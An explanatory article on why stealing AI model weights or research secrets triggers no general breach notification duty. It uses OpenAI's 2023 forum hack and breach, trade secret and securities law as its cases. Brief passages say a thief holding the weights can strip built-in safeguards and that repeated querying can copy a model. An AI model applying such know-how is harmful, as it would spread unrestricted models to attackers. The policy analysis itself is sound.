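# Why Theft of AI Model Weights and Research Secrets Triggers No General Breach Notification Duty

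## What was taken from OpenAI in 2023, and who was told?

Breach notification laws require an organization to tell the people concerned, and often a regulator, when an intruder obtains personal data it holds. An AI company also has trained models, the code that produced them, and unpublished knowledge of how to build better ones, all of which a thief may want far more than customer records. If an intruder copies these without obtaining personal data, the company usually has no general legal duty to tell anybody. Since 2025 a few jurisdictions have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and some of these require companies to report certain incidents to the authorities. Whether they cover a given theft depends on what the thief took and how each law defines an incident.

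The usual example is an intrusion in early 2023 at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. The public learned of it in July 2024.

### The forum hack

The New York Times first reported the theft on July 4, 2024, and the fullest reprint is the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). According to this account, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's AI designs from an online forum where employees discussed their newest work. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board of directors. They made no public statement and did not contact the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

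OpenAI's executives decided against going public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, since they thought the hacker was acting alone and had "no known ties" to any foreign state.

One reason concerned whether customers' information leaked, which is close to the question of whether breach notification laws apply, since those laws are triggered by the exposure of personal data. The other concerned who the hacker was, which is hard to establish, and "no known ties" is a weaker finding than "no ties". OpenAI assessed the hacker's ties by itself, and the FBI could not check that assessment because it did not know about the breach.

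Nearly everything above comes from two people who spoke to the Times anonymously. OpenAI confirmed much less. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois referred to "this incident, which we addressed and shared with our board" in a reply that was mainly about a former employee. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), published four days after the Times story, quotes an emailed statement in which the company added that it had told employees as well as the board, and that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". FOX Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024) includes an almost identical statement.

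OpenAI has confirmed that an incident occurred, that it fixed the cause, and that its board and staff heard about it in 2023. Its statements did not describe what the hacker took, who the hacker was, or why it had not told the public. The two reasons for its silence, which later accounts often repeat as the company's own explanation, became public through the anonymous sources. A photo caption in the FOX Business article attributes to OpenAI the claim that the systems housing its AI tools were unaffected, but the body of the article attributes it to the Times.

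The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a Malaysian reprint, lacks both the clause about the board and the sentence in which Bourgeois acknowledged the incident, so anyone who read only that copy would have found no confirmation from OpenAI.

### The memo and the dismissal

The former employee was Leopold Aschenbrenner. He joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on its new "superalignment" team, which was set up to find ways to control future AI systems much smarter than people. The Times reported that after the breach he sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported his dismissal, citing one unnamed person,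 but its reporters could not establish what he and a second dismissed researcher had supposedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his side in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 podcast interview with Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights and "key algorithmic secrets" from foreign actors. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom found it helpful. A few weeks later "a major security incident" occurred, and he passed the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy about this. Human resources gave him an official warning, and someone in the department told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

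The alleged leak involved a different document, in which he had brainstormed the safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches human ability across the board). He had shared it with three outside researchers for comment, which he said was normal practice at the time, and he said he had first removed the one sensitive detail. When he pressed the company to say what was confidential in the document, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him outright that he would have received only a warning for the leak if he had not already been warned over the memo. He acknowledged that he had not always been diplomatic.

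Transformer summarized the interview that week in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, and OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment. A month later Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his claims, including those about its security. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, Goldman (2025) reported that leaking was still the official reason for the firing and that Aschenbrenner still said the real reason was the memo. The two accounts contradict each other on whether the memo led to his firing. Aschenbrenner's rests on his own report of what OpenAI's representatives told him, and the company's rests on a spokesperson's short denial.

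The dates are also a problem. According to OpenAI, the board had heard about the forum hack before Aschenbrenner arrived, but he placed the "major security incident" some weeks after a memo he wrote as an employee. The Times took his podcast remark as an allusion to the forum hack. A footnote at that point in Patel's transcript corrects an earlier link, saying the linked item was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The simplest reading that fits both accounts is that OpenAI had two security incidents in 2023 and the public has a description of only one. Someone may also have the order of events wrong. Outsiders cannot tell which, because OpenAI did not have to file a record of either event with anyone who might publish it.

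The public's knowledge of the breach comes from insiders who took a risk. When Aschenbrenner left OpenAI, the company offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed an agreement that would have limited what he could say. He refused, which not everyone would do or could afford to do.

On July 22, 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity and, citing the Times story in a footnote, how the company planned to prevent anyone from "stealing an AI model, research, or intellectual property". They asked twelve questions in all, but did not ask why OpenAI had told no authority about the intrusion or whether there had been others. NDTV, in *CEO Sam Altman also took to twitter to reassure the company's commitment*, reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer,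 wrote in reply that OpenAI was committed to rigorous safety protocols at every stage and that employees had ways to raise concerns.

### What a thief gains

The senators' phrase runs together several things that are worth keeping apart, because a thief can do very different things with them.

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has a working model that can be run on suitable hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose owner keeps the weights private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the report, stolen weights pose risks similar to those of weights a developer publishes on purpose, but a thief may run the model without the usual mitigations and has no reputation, legal exposure or paying customers to worry about. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research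 agenda, notes that many safeguards are part of the weights or sit very close to them, so an adversary with the file can remove them and pass on an unrestricted copy.

A thief would still have to pay to run a stolen model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a scenario in which the computing power used to train leading models levels off at about that of OpenAI's GPT-4, while the power used to run them for users (called inference) grows a hundredfold. Stolen weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model, which falls about fourfold a year as algorithms and chips improve. For example, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $25 million to match a year later and about $6 million a year after that. Running the model at the scale of a commercial service would cost far more than training it.

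This argument is good for rivals who want to sell a stolen model. It is much weaker for a thief with one narrow purpose, such as breaking into a particular network, who needs only enough computing power for that job. It also equates the value of the theft with the training cost saved, which is the wrong measure for a thief who could not have trained the model at any price.

Source code is the human-readable instructions that engineers write to build software. An AI company has code for preparing data and training models, code for serving the finished models to users, and a lot of ordinary internal code. A thief can use stolen training code to build a model, but only with the necessary data and computing power. The other code is more useful for attacks, because a thief can search it for flaws, and it sometimes contains passwords or access keys that its owners forgot to remove. Even a theft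 that takes no weights can therefore make a later theft of weights easier.

Research secrets, also called "algorithmic secrets" or "algorithmic insights", are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train models, including ideas, recipes and experimental results. A thief cannot run a research secret but can use it to save time. A rival laboratory that learns which method worked can skip the experiments that led to it, and learning which methods failed may be worth nearly as much. The rival still needs its own engineers, chips and data, so a small group with bad intentions gains little, while a well-funded competitor or a state program may gain a lot.

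According to the sources, the forum hacker read and copied conversations about designs but got no further. The Star also reported, in a caption, that the breach exposed internal discussions but not the code behind OpenAI's systems. Nobody has published what was in those conversations, so outsiders cannot judge how much time they could have saved anyone.

Weights and research secrets also differ in how a company would notice their loss, which matters for any law that depends on the company knowing. Weights are large files, so monitoring can in principle catch someone moving them out of a network, and the company can later say with some confidence whether exfiltration, the copying of data out of a system without permission, took place. Research secrets can leave as a few paragraphs of text or in somebody's memory. An intruder who only reads a forum may get everything of value, and the company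 may see only a suspicious login.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. That finding covers only thefts that somebody detected and made public. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and cybersecurity specialist whom Jackson consulted about the OpenAI case, thought it was likely one of many, with state-backed groups and mercenaries targeting models, training data and technical research.

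### Three ways of telling

People who complain that OpenAI "didn't disclose" the hack may have any of three things in mind.

A notification duty is a legal duty to tell the people whose data an intruder has exposed, and often a regulator as well. In a recent case, Fireworks AI, which runs AI systems for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. The thieves took account and billing information, access credentials and, in the second intrusion, datasets (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks told the affected customers and posted a public bulletin, which it updated on November 9. Notion, a software company and one of those customers, then published its own notice.

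Fireworks disclosed its intrusions within weeks, while OpenAI said nothing publicly about its own for more than a year. The difference may come from whose information was taken rather than from the companies' principles. Fireworks had lost other people's information, and those people could be harmed if they didn't know to change their credentials and check their invoices. Contracts also often require suppliers to warn business customers, regardless of statute. If the sources are right, the OpenAI hacker took only OpenAI's own information, so the company had no customers to warn.

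A reporting duty is a legal duty to tell a public authority about an incident, usually in confidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses such systems in other industries, including the U.S. road safety regulator's portal for reports of vehicle defects. According to the report, these systems are meant to pool information that officials can use to warn users, write better rules or work out good practice. Some accept anonymous or confidential reports so that companies have less reason to hold back. The authority has to read the reports and judge how reliable they are. Where national security is the concern, it could act on a single report without waiting for a pattern across many.

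Public disclosure means telling everyone, whether a law requires it or the company chooses to. Notification can have the same effect in practice, because a company that has to write to thousands of customers cannot expect the letter to stay private. Notion's notice shows how quickly the news can pass down the chain. But a company can fully meet a reporting duty with a confidential report, and the public may never find out.

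OpenAI did none of the three in 2023. It did tell its staff and its board, which had some value, since a board that knows of a breach can press managers to improve security. Aschenbrenner believed that his memo had led the board to do so. But employees and directors owe the company confidentiality, so telling them did not inform anyone outside it.

### Four questions for any such law

Laws that require companies to disclose incidents vary widely, and their names are a poor guide to what they do. Four questions help establish what a given law requires.

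*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that existing rules variously place reporting obligations on those who develop, provide or deploy AI systems. Who is covered matters in a theft because the copy that is stolen may be held by someone other than the developer. The second Fireworks intrusion, for example, began at an outside cloud provider that hosted some of the company's research machines. If a law covers only a model's developer and the thief takes the weights from a hosting company, it may be unclear whether anyone has to report. Many laws also have size thresholds that exclude smaller companies.

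The trigger is the event that brings the duty to notify into force. It can be unauthorized access to a system, the copying of data out of it, or harm that follows. It can also depend on the kind of information involved, and breach notification laws generally don't cover research secrets. A law may require a company to report only after somebody has misused what was stolen, which could be far too late to help if the thief took model weights.

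A notification law might require a company to tell the affected individuals, a regulator, the police, an intelligence agency, investors or the public about a theft. Each can use the information differently. For example, a customer can change a password, and a counterintelligence service can look for the same intruder at other laboratories.

A reporting deadline has a length and a starting point, and the starting point is usually harder to define. Fireworks discovered its first intrusion on October 6. The attack on its cloud provider came on October 23, and the intruder used it to reach the company's own machines a day later. A law could start the deadline at the intrusion, at its discovery, or only when the company concludes that the event is serious enough to report. The *Open Problems* paper finds that current frameworks ask for different dates, and that it remains unsettled how a report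 should express uncertainty about them.

Faster reports also contain less, because a company that has to report within a day or two will not know much. The European Commission therefore has companies report in several steps. It first asks only what went wrong and what the likely cause was, and leaves the definitive root cause for a final report. According to the same paper, how much an initial report should explain is still an open question, and broad questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

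OpenAI held personal data about a great many ChatGPT users, so general breach notification laws applied to it. But the sources said the forum hacker stole design discussions, and nothing about customers or partners. If that is right, the hack did not trigger those laws, and they did not require OpenAI to notify anyone.

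## Why do breach notification laws cover only personal data?

Breach notification began in California with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), which took effect on July 1, 2003, and made companies tell Californians when an intruder had obtained their information. In the bill's opening section, the legislature explained that businesses and agencies were collecting ever more personal information, and that criminals were using it to open credit card accounts, write bad checks and buy cars in other people's names. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had received 1,932 identity theft cases in 2000, more than double the number a year earlier. The state's attorney general said victims had to act quickly to limit the damage, so the legislature concluded that they needed to be notified quickly.

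These findings describe what happens when a thief takes information that a company holds about somebody. The company finds out, but the person does not, and that person is the one who can freeze their credit, watch their bank statements or change a password they have reused elsewhere. A prompt letter tells them about the theft while those steps can still help. More than twenty years later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 446* (2025), a staff analysis of a bill to speed up these letters, still justified the law in this way.

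Few states followed California until February 2005, when ChoicePoint, a company that collected and sold records about consumers, wrote to about 35,000 Californians to tell them that fraudsters posing as legitimate customers had obtained their details. No state law obliged ChoicePoint to write to victims elsewhere, and it wrote to more than 100,000 of them only after officials in other states objected. Other legislatures then passed their own laws, and every state had one by 2018, when Alabama and South Dakota passed theirs.

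State breach notification laws differ in what they cover. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, found that 22 of them explicitly cover biometric data such as fingerprints, 24 cover medical information, and only nine extend the duty to paper records. California has expanded its list since 2002, when a company had to notify only if the thief got a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license or state identity card number, or an account number with its access code. The list now also includes medical, health insurance, biometric and genetic data, records from license plate readers, and the login details of online accounts. All of these additions are information about a person, so the statute still does not cover a company's own secrets.

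### A stolen weights file in California

Suppose an intruder copies only a file of model weights from an AI company in San Francisco. The relevant law is section 1798.82 of the California Civil Code, and GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reprints the current text in full.

The section applies to anyone who does business in California and owns or licenses computerized data that includes personal information. The company easily meets this condition because it has customers and employees. The condition depends on all the data the company holds, so what the intruder took does not matter yet.

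The duty also depends on a "breach of the security of the system". The statute defines this as an unauthorized acquisition of computerized data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information the business maintains. The theft of the weights is an unauthorized acquisition of computerized data, but it does not meet the definition because it does not compromise anyone's personal information.

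Theft of the weights does not trigger the duty just because the intruder could probably have reached customer records too. The business must know or reasonably believe that an unauthorized person acquired the personal information. In practice the company decides this from its own logs. If the logs are poor, it may be unable to rule out that customer data was also taken, and it must then decide what it reasonably believes.

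Even if the theft of a weights file qualified as a breach, the file would not contain "personal information." That term covers only a first name or initial and a last name combined with an item on a statutory list, or a username or email address combined with the password or security answer that opens the account. A weights file is a long series of numbers and contains neither combination.

The company therefore has no one to notify, because it owes the notice to each Californian whose personal information the thief acquired, and the thief acquired none. The required contents of the notice also don't fit the theft of a weights file. The notice must list the types of personal information involved, and its headings include "What You Can Do". If the breach exposed Social Security numbers or government identity numbers and the business was its source, the notice must also offer any appropriate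 identity theft services free for at least a year.

The company would not have to report the theft to the state either, because it must send the attorney general a sample copy of its notification letter only when it has to notify more than 500 Californians.

The same limit applies to companies that store data for others. A business that maintains personal information it does not own must notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach. If a cloud provider lost an AI developer's weights, this provision would not require the provider to tell the developer, because the weights are not personal information. A well-drafted contract between the two companies probably would.

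### The same file under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. The directive it replaced contained no specific duty to notify breaches, as the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of European data protection regulators, noted in its GDPR guidance.

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. This is wider than California's definition because access alone is enough. An intruder who reads a document containing personal data has caused a breach even without copying it. The same rule would be useful in a law about research secrets, which a thief can steal by reading.

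The GDPR's definition of personal data is also wider. Article 4(1) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. The information need not appear on a list of sensitive items or include a name. But it must concern a person, and on the ordinary view a weights file does not. Stealing one therefore falls outside the definition of a personal data breach in Article 4(12) and does not trigger the notification duties in Articles 33 and 34.

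Article 33 requires the controller (the organization that decides why and how to use personal data) to notify the regulator of a personal data breach unless the breach probably poses no risk to people's rights and freedoms, according to Advisera's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, which reprints the article. This risk test only excuses a controller from a duty that a personal data breach has already created. The theft of a capable AI model therefore doesn't trigger the duty just because a criminal using the model without safeguards might well put people at risk, for example through fraud or attacks on hospitals.

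Article 34 of the GDPR, as reprinted in IITR's *EU General Data Protection Regulation (EU GDPR) Article 34*, requires the controller to tell the data subject, the person the data is about, when a breach is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The notice must describe the breach in clear and plain language and give recommendations. Like California's law, Article 34 presumes that the recipient can act on the advice.

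Gold (2026), a lawyer who advises companies on data breaches, reaches the same conclusion about breach notification statutes in general. In *A new day has dawned*, he writes that when an adversary extracts model weights, nobody's Social Security number or account information has been accessed. He also describes a kind of theft that involves no break-in, in which an attacker sends a model thousands of queries and uses the answers to reconstruct an approximation of it. Each query may look like ordinary use. California's statute would not cover this method even if the legislature added weights to the list, unless it also changed what counts as unauthorized acquisition.

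### Who counts as the victim

Breach notification laws largely rest on the idea that people have a claim to know when a company loses information in which they have an interest. A company that loses personal data is a victim of the intruder, but the people the data describes also have an interest in it, so the company has to tell them. When a company's own model weights or research secrets are stolen, the company is the only party with a recognized interest in their secrecy, so no one else has the same claim to be told.

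The remedies are also meant for the people whose data was taken. California put the 2002 duty in a part of its Civil Code that lets injured customers sue for damages, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts 24 jurisdictions whose laws explicitly let individuals sue over notification failures. A theft of weights would give no customer such a claim. Apart from securities and industry-specific rules, American law generally lets theft victims decide whether to report the theft.

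Outsiders have a stake in an AI company's secrets, because a thief could use a stolen model to attack them. But breach notification laws are built on self-protection, and the company cannot know in advance whom the thief will attack. A letter could also tell recipients little beyond the usual advice to be careful. When customers' passwords are stolen, by contrast, the company has a list of those customers, and each can stop the thief by changing the password. The risk to outsiders therefore supports a duty to tell somebody who could act on everyone's behalf, which is a different kind of duty with a different justification.

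### When a theft is mixed

Real intrusions rarely separate research secrets from personal data as clearly as the weights example does. Employees discuss research in the same systems they use for everything else, so an archive of internal messages may contain a training recipe alongside a shared password or a scan of someone's passport.

California law and the GDPR can treat such an archive differently. Names attached to work messages do not trigger the California statute, because a name counts only when combined with a listed item. Under the GDPR, the same messages are personal data because they relate to identified employees. Whether the company has to notify the regulator would then depend on the risk to those employees, which may be slight if the messages only discuss model designs. However, the GDPR probably did not cover American employees' posts on OpenAI's forum. It reaches companies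 without an EU establishment mainly when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behavior, and OpenAI announced its first EU office, in Dublin, in September 2023, months after the forum hack.

Suppose an intruder steals an archive containing the complete design of an unreleased model and, in a thread about a conference, the passport numbers of thirty Californian employees. The employees' names and passport numbers trigger the California statute, so the company has to write to all thirty. The letter must say that passport numbers were taken and describe the incident in general terms if the company can. Nothing requires the company to mention the model design, and it has good reason not to, since some recipients may have left for competitors. The company would not have to send the attorney general a copy, because thirty recipients is below the 500-resident threshold.

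The company would report a larger leak to the authorities, but the report would still be about the people whose data leaked. Under the GDPR, for example, it would describe the categories and approximate number of people and records affected and the likely consequences of the personal data breach. Data protection regulators could ask further questions, but they have no particular reason to ask about model designs and little expertise in judging what the loss of those designs would mean.

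Such notices could still alert outsiders that something had happened. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, 36 of the 51 jurisdictions require companies to report breaches to the attorney general or another state agency, and 21 list them on public websites. A journalist could find an AI company there and start asking questions. But when intruders steal a company's most valuable research, whether the public learns of the intrusion may depend on whether enough personal details happened to be stored with the research.

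Gold describes the resulting dilemma for companies, which may cause alarm and invite lawsuits if they notify unnecessarily but may have to answer to a regulator if they keep quiet and the incident comes out later. The California text is clearer than this suggests for a theft of weights alone, but the uncertainty is real for mixed thefts and for models that arguably contain personal information themselves.

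The argument that model weights contain personal data starts from the fact that models can sometimes reproduce text they were trained on. In 2024, California's AB 1008 extended the definition of personal information in the California Consumer Privacy Act to AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". According to *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* by Francis, Do and Gray, an earlier draft had named model weights, and regulators in Hamburg and Denmark took the view that a model is not in itself personal data. AB 1008 did not change California's breach notification law, section 1798.82, so it does not make stolen weights notifiable there. In Europe, the GDPR uses the same definition of personal data for breach notification as for its other rules, so a regulator who disagreed with Hamburg could treat the theft of weights as a personal data breach.

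### Whether notification works

The case for these laws is that people who are warned can protect themselves. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) tested this using consumers' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the study could compare the change in identity theft in states that had just passed a law with the change over the same period in states that had not. After allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends, it estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

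The effect is modest and may not be robust. An earlier version of the paper from 2008, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The method may understate the benefit, because people who have just received a breach letter may be more likely to complain to the Commission, which would make identity theft appear to rise. Companies that must write to customers in one state also often write to those in others, as ChoicePoint did, so states without a law got some of the benefit. The method could also overstate the benefit, because states did not adopt the laws at random, and a legislature worried enough to pass one may have taken other measures against identity theft at about the same time. According to the paper, no more than 35 percent of known identity thefts came from corporate breaches, so even perfect letters would not prevent most identity theft.

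*More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020), which examined breaches and identity theft from 2005 to 2017, again found that breach notification laws reduced identity theft only slightly. It also found that states with more breaches had more identity theft largely because those states were larger.

For the RAND Corporation's *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (2016), Ablon, Heaton, Lavery and colleagues asked American adults how they had responded to breach notices. About a quarter recalled receiving a notice in the previous year, and 44 percent of those had already heard about the breach from another source. Sixty-two percent accepted free credit monitoring, but only 11 percent stopped dealing with the company. Because the survey relied on recall, it probably left out people who threw the notice away unread.

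*How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit* (Mikhed and Vogan, 2018) uses credit records rather than people's memories to study a 2012 breach at South Carolina's tax agency. A large share of the people directly exposed took up fraud protection straight afterward, while those exposed only to news coverage of the breach hardly reacted. This is one breach in one state, but it fits the rationale of the 2002 statute well, because people acted when they had clear evidence that the breach concerned them.

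That finding weakens the case for publicly announcing thefts of model weights on the same grounds, because such an announcement, like the news coverage, would not tell any particular reader that they were affected. Romanosky and his coauthors also discussed the possibility that the laws lead companies to invest more in security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of having to notify. A duty to disclose stolen secrets could have that effect even if no recipient could do anything with the information. But their 6.1 percent estimate combines the effects of better security and warned customers, so it cannot show how much each contributed, and no study of identity theft can settle how AI companies would respond.

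### Deadlines

Many warnings came too late to be useful. The 2002 statute required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", but set no deadline. In June 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the attorney general had received notices of more than 240 large breaches that year, and that companies had reported many of them over a year after the intruder first got access. Companies have had to send the attorney general a copy of large notices since 2012, according to the law firm Pillsbury, also without a deadline.

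California's SB 446, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 3, 2025, set a deadline for breach notices. Since January 1, 2026, companies have had to tell affected people within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach or being notified of it. If the breach involves more than 500 Californians, they must also send the attorney general a copy of the notice within 15 days of notifying those people. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0, and the committee had no opposition on file.

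Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which supported the bill, reports that only about 10 percent of California notices from 2020 to 2025 would have met a 30-day deadline. That figure counts from the date of the breach, but the new deadline runs from its discovery. Intruders often go unnoticed for weeks or months, so the true share was presumably higher. A company may also take longer than 30 days if the police say that notice would impede a criminal investigation, or if it needs the time to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems. The last exception has been in the law since 2002, and a slow company could rely on it.

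California is now among the strictest states. According to the same survey, 20 states set a deadline in days. Five of them, including New York, allow 30 days, ten allow 45, and five allow 60. The other 30 states and the District of Columbia still use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay".

The European deadline is much shorter, because the first notice goes to a regulator and can be incomplete. Controllers have 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, and must explain any longer delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this to 96 hours as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. LexBlog (2025) explains that the proposal would also raise the threshold for notifying the regulator. Companies would have to report only breaches likely to result in a high risk, instead of all breaches except those unlikely to result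 in any risk. Regulators would then be even less likely to learn of a stolen archive of work messages.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. It also supports a 96-hour deadline, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). But White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position when the Council announced its agreement. The 72-hour rule stays in force until the institutions agree on a final text.

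## Do other United States laws require a company to report stolen secrets?

Several American laws on theft, hacking and corporate honesty do not depend on personal data, so they might apply where breach notification laws do not. In the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no federal law aimed specifically at developers of highly capable AI, and no general duty on them to disclose dangerous behavior by their models. But they noted that general corporate laws still apply to some AI incidents. They were writing about models that misbehave, not models that are stolen, but the same laws are the obvious candidates to cover a theft.

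### Trade secret law

Federal trade secret law best fits what AI companies stand to lose. A trade secret can be almost any business or technical information. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must be valuable because others do not know it and cannot easily work it out by honest means. Closed model weights, private source code and research secrets, including records of failed experiments, can meet this definition, but published weights cannot.

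The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing a trade secret a federal crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government and up to 10 years if it is for commercial gain. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners sue in federal court, where a judge can order the defendant to stop using the secret and to pay damages.

Neither statute requires the owner to tell anyone about the theft. Both prohibit the theft and give the owner rights that it can use or ignore. Whether the OpenAI forum hacker had foreign ties would matter to a prosecutor choosing between the two crimes, but OpenAI didn't have to report the hack either way.

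The owner's only deadline is for suing, which it must do within three years of when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it. OpenAI's executives knew about the forum hack by April 2023, so the company's right to sue the hacker under the 2016 act would ordinarily have expired by April 2026. Prosecutors generally have five years from the crime, which gives them until 2028, but they can only bring charges if they know about the theft, and OpenAI never told the FBI.

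A company can also generally stay silent about someone else's crime without breaking the law. The federal law against misprision of felony punishes people who know of a felony and conceal it, but courts require an active step, such as lying to investigators or destroying evidence.

The requirement of secrecy gives the owner further reasons to keep quiet. A theft does not by itself end the legal protection, but the protection ends once the information becomes generally known. A public announcement makes that a little more likely, since rivals learn from it that a copy is in circulation and perhaps what it contains. If the company later sues, the defendant can also argue that the company never took reasonable measures to protect the secret, and the company's own account of how the intruder got in would be useful evidence. Courts do not demand perfect security, so one intrusion rarely defeats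 a claim, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer not to publish that account.

These reasons for silence are much weaker against a confidential report to the police. In a criminal case under the 1996 act, the judge must take the steps needed to keep the secret confidential, and the owner can make its arguments under seal. The 2016 act also gives owners a reason to contact rivals privately, because a rival that receives a stolen secret is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that somebody had obtained it improperly. A company that suspects a competitor has its training recipe can write to that competitor, which can then no longer claim it didn't know. The letter helps protect the secret but does not notify any authority.

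The public often hears about these thefts only when somebody goes to court. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying files about the company's AI chips and computing systems in 2022, and outsiders found out when prosecutors announced charges in March 2024. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. The owner decides whether to bring a civil case, and may well choose not to if it can't identify the thief or if the thief is abroad and out of reach.

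Under the 2016 act, individuals also cannot be held liable under trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected crime. An OpenAI employee could therefore have told the FBI about the forum hack, even if explaining it meant describing some of what the hacker had read. But this immunity does not stop an employer from dismissing the employee, so few people would want to rely on it.

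### Securities rules

Listed companies must sometimes disclose the theft of secrets. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for telling investors about important events, they must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. They must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely impact on the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines an incident broadly enough to include unauthorized access to any information on systems that the company owns or uses, so the theft of weights or research notes qualifies even if they were on a cloud provider's machines.

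F5, a Seattle company whose BIG-IP products manage and protect network traffic, disclosed a theft of this kind in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reports that F5 discovered the intrusion on August 9. Hackers working for a foreign state had taken parts of the BIG-IP source code and details of flaws that F5 was still working on. *F5 Security Incident*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, adds that they took some customers' configuration data, but that investigators found no sign they had reached the customer databases. F5 (2025) said in its filing that the Justice Department had determined on September 12 that a delay was warranted, which the rule allows when disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. F5 had seen no material impact on its operations and was still assessing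 the effect on its finances. The public learned of the theft about ten weeks after F5 did, far sooner than it learned of the OpenAI forum hack.

Whether this duty applies to an AI developer depends on whether its shares are listed. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for many years. SpaceX, which owns Grok developer xAI, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic followed in November, and Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes it as the first major AI lab to become publicly traded. OpenAI is still private, so it would have no duty under Item 1.05 if a hacker copied its forum again.

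The SEC rule is also a poor measure of danger, because materiality is about investors. A company worth over a trillion dollars could reasonably decide that losing the weights of an older model would not hurt its share price, even though a criminal could still use the model for attacks. The value of stolen research secrets is even harder to estimate. The four days start only once the company has decided that the incident is material, and the SEC requires it to decide without unreasonable delay but sets no number of days. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024. Only 15 used Item 1.05, and the other 26 filed under a voluntary item. Such counts omit companies that decided an incident was immaterial and filed nothing.

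A company that does describe a theft must not play it down. In October 2024 the email security company Mimecast agreed to pay the SEC $990,000 over how it had described an intrusion. The SEC said, among other things, that Mimecast had failed to disclose what kind of source code the hackers took.

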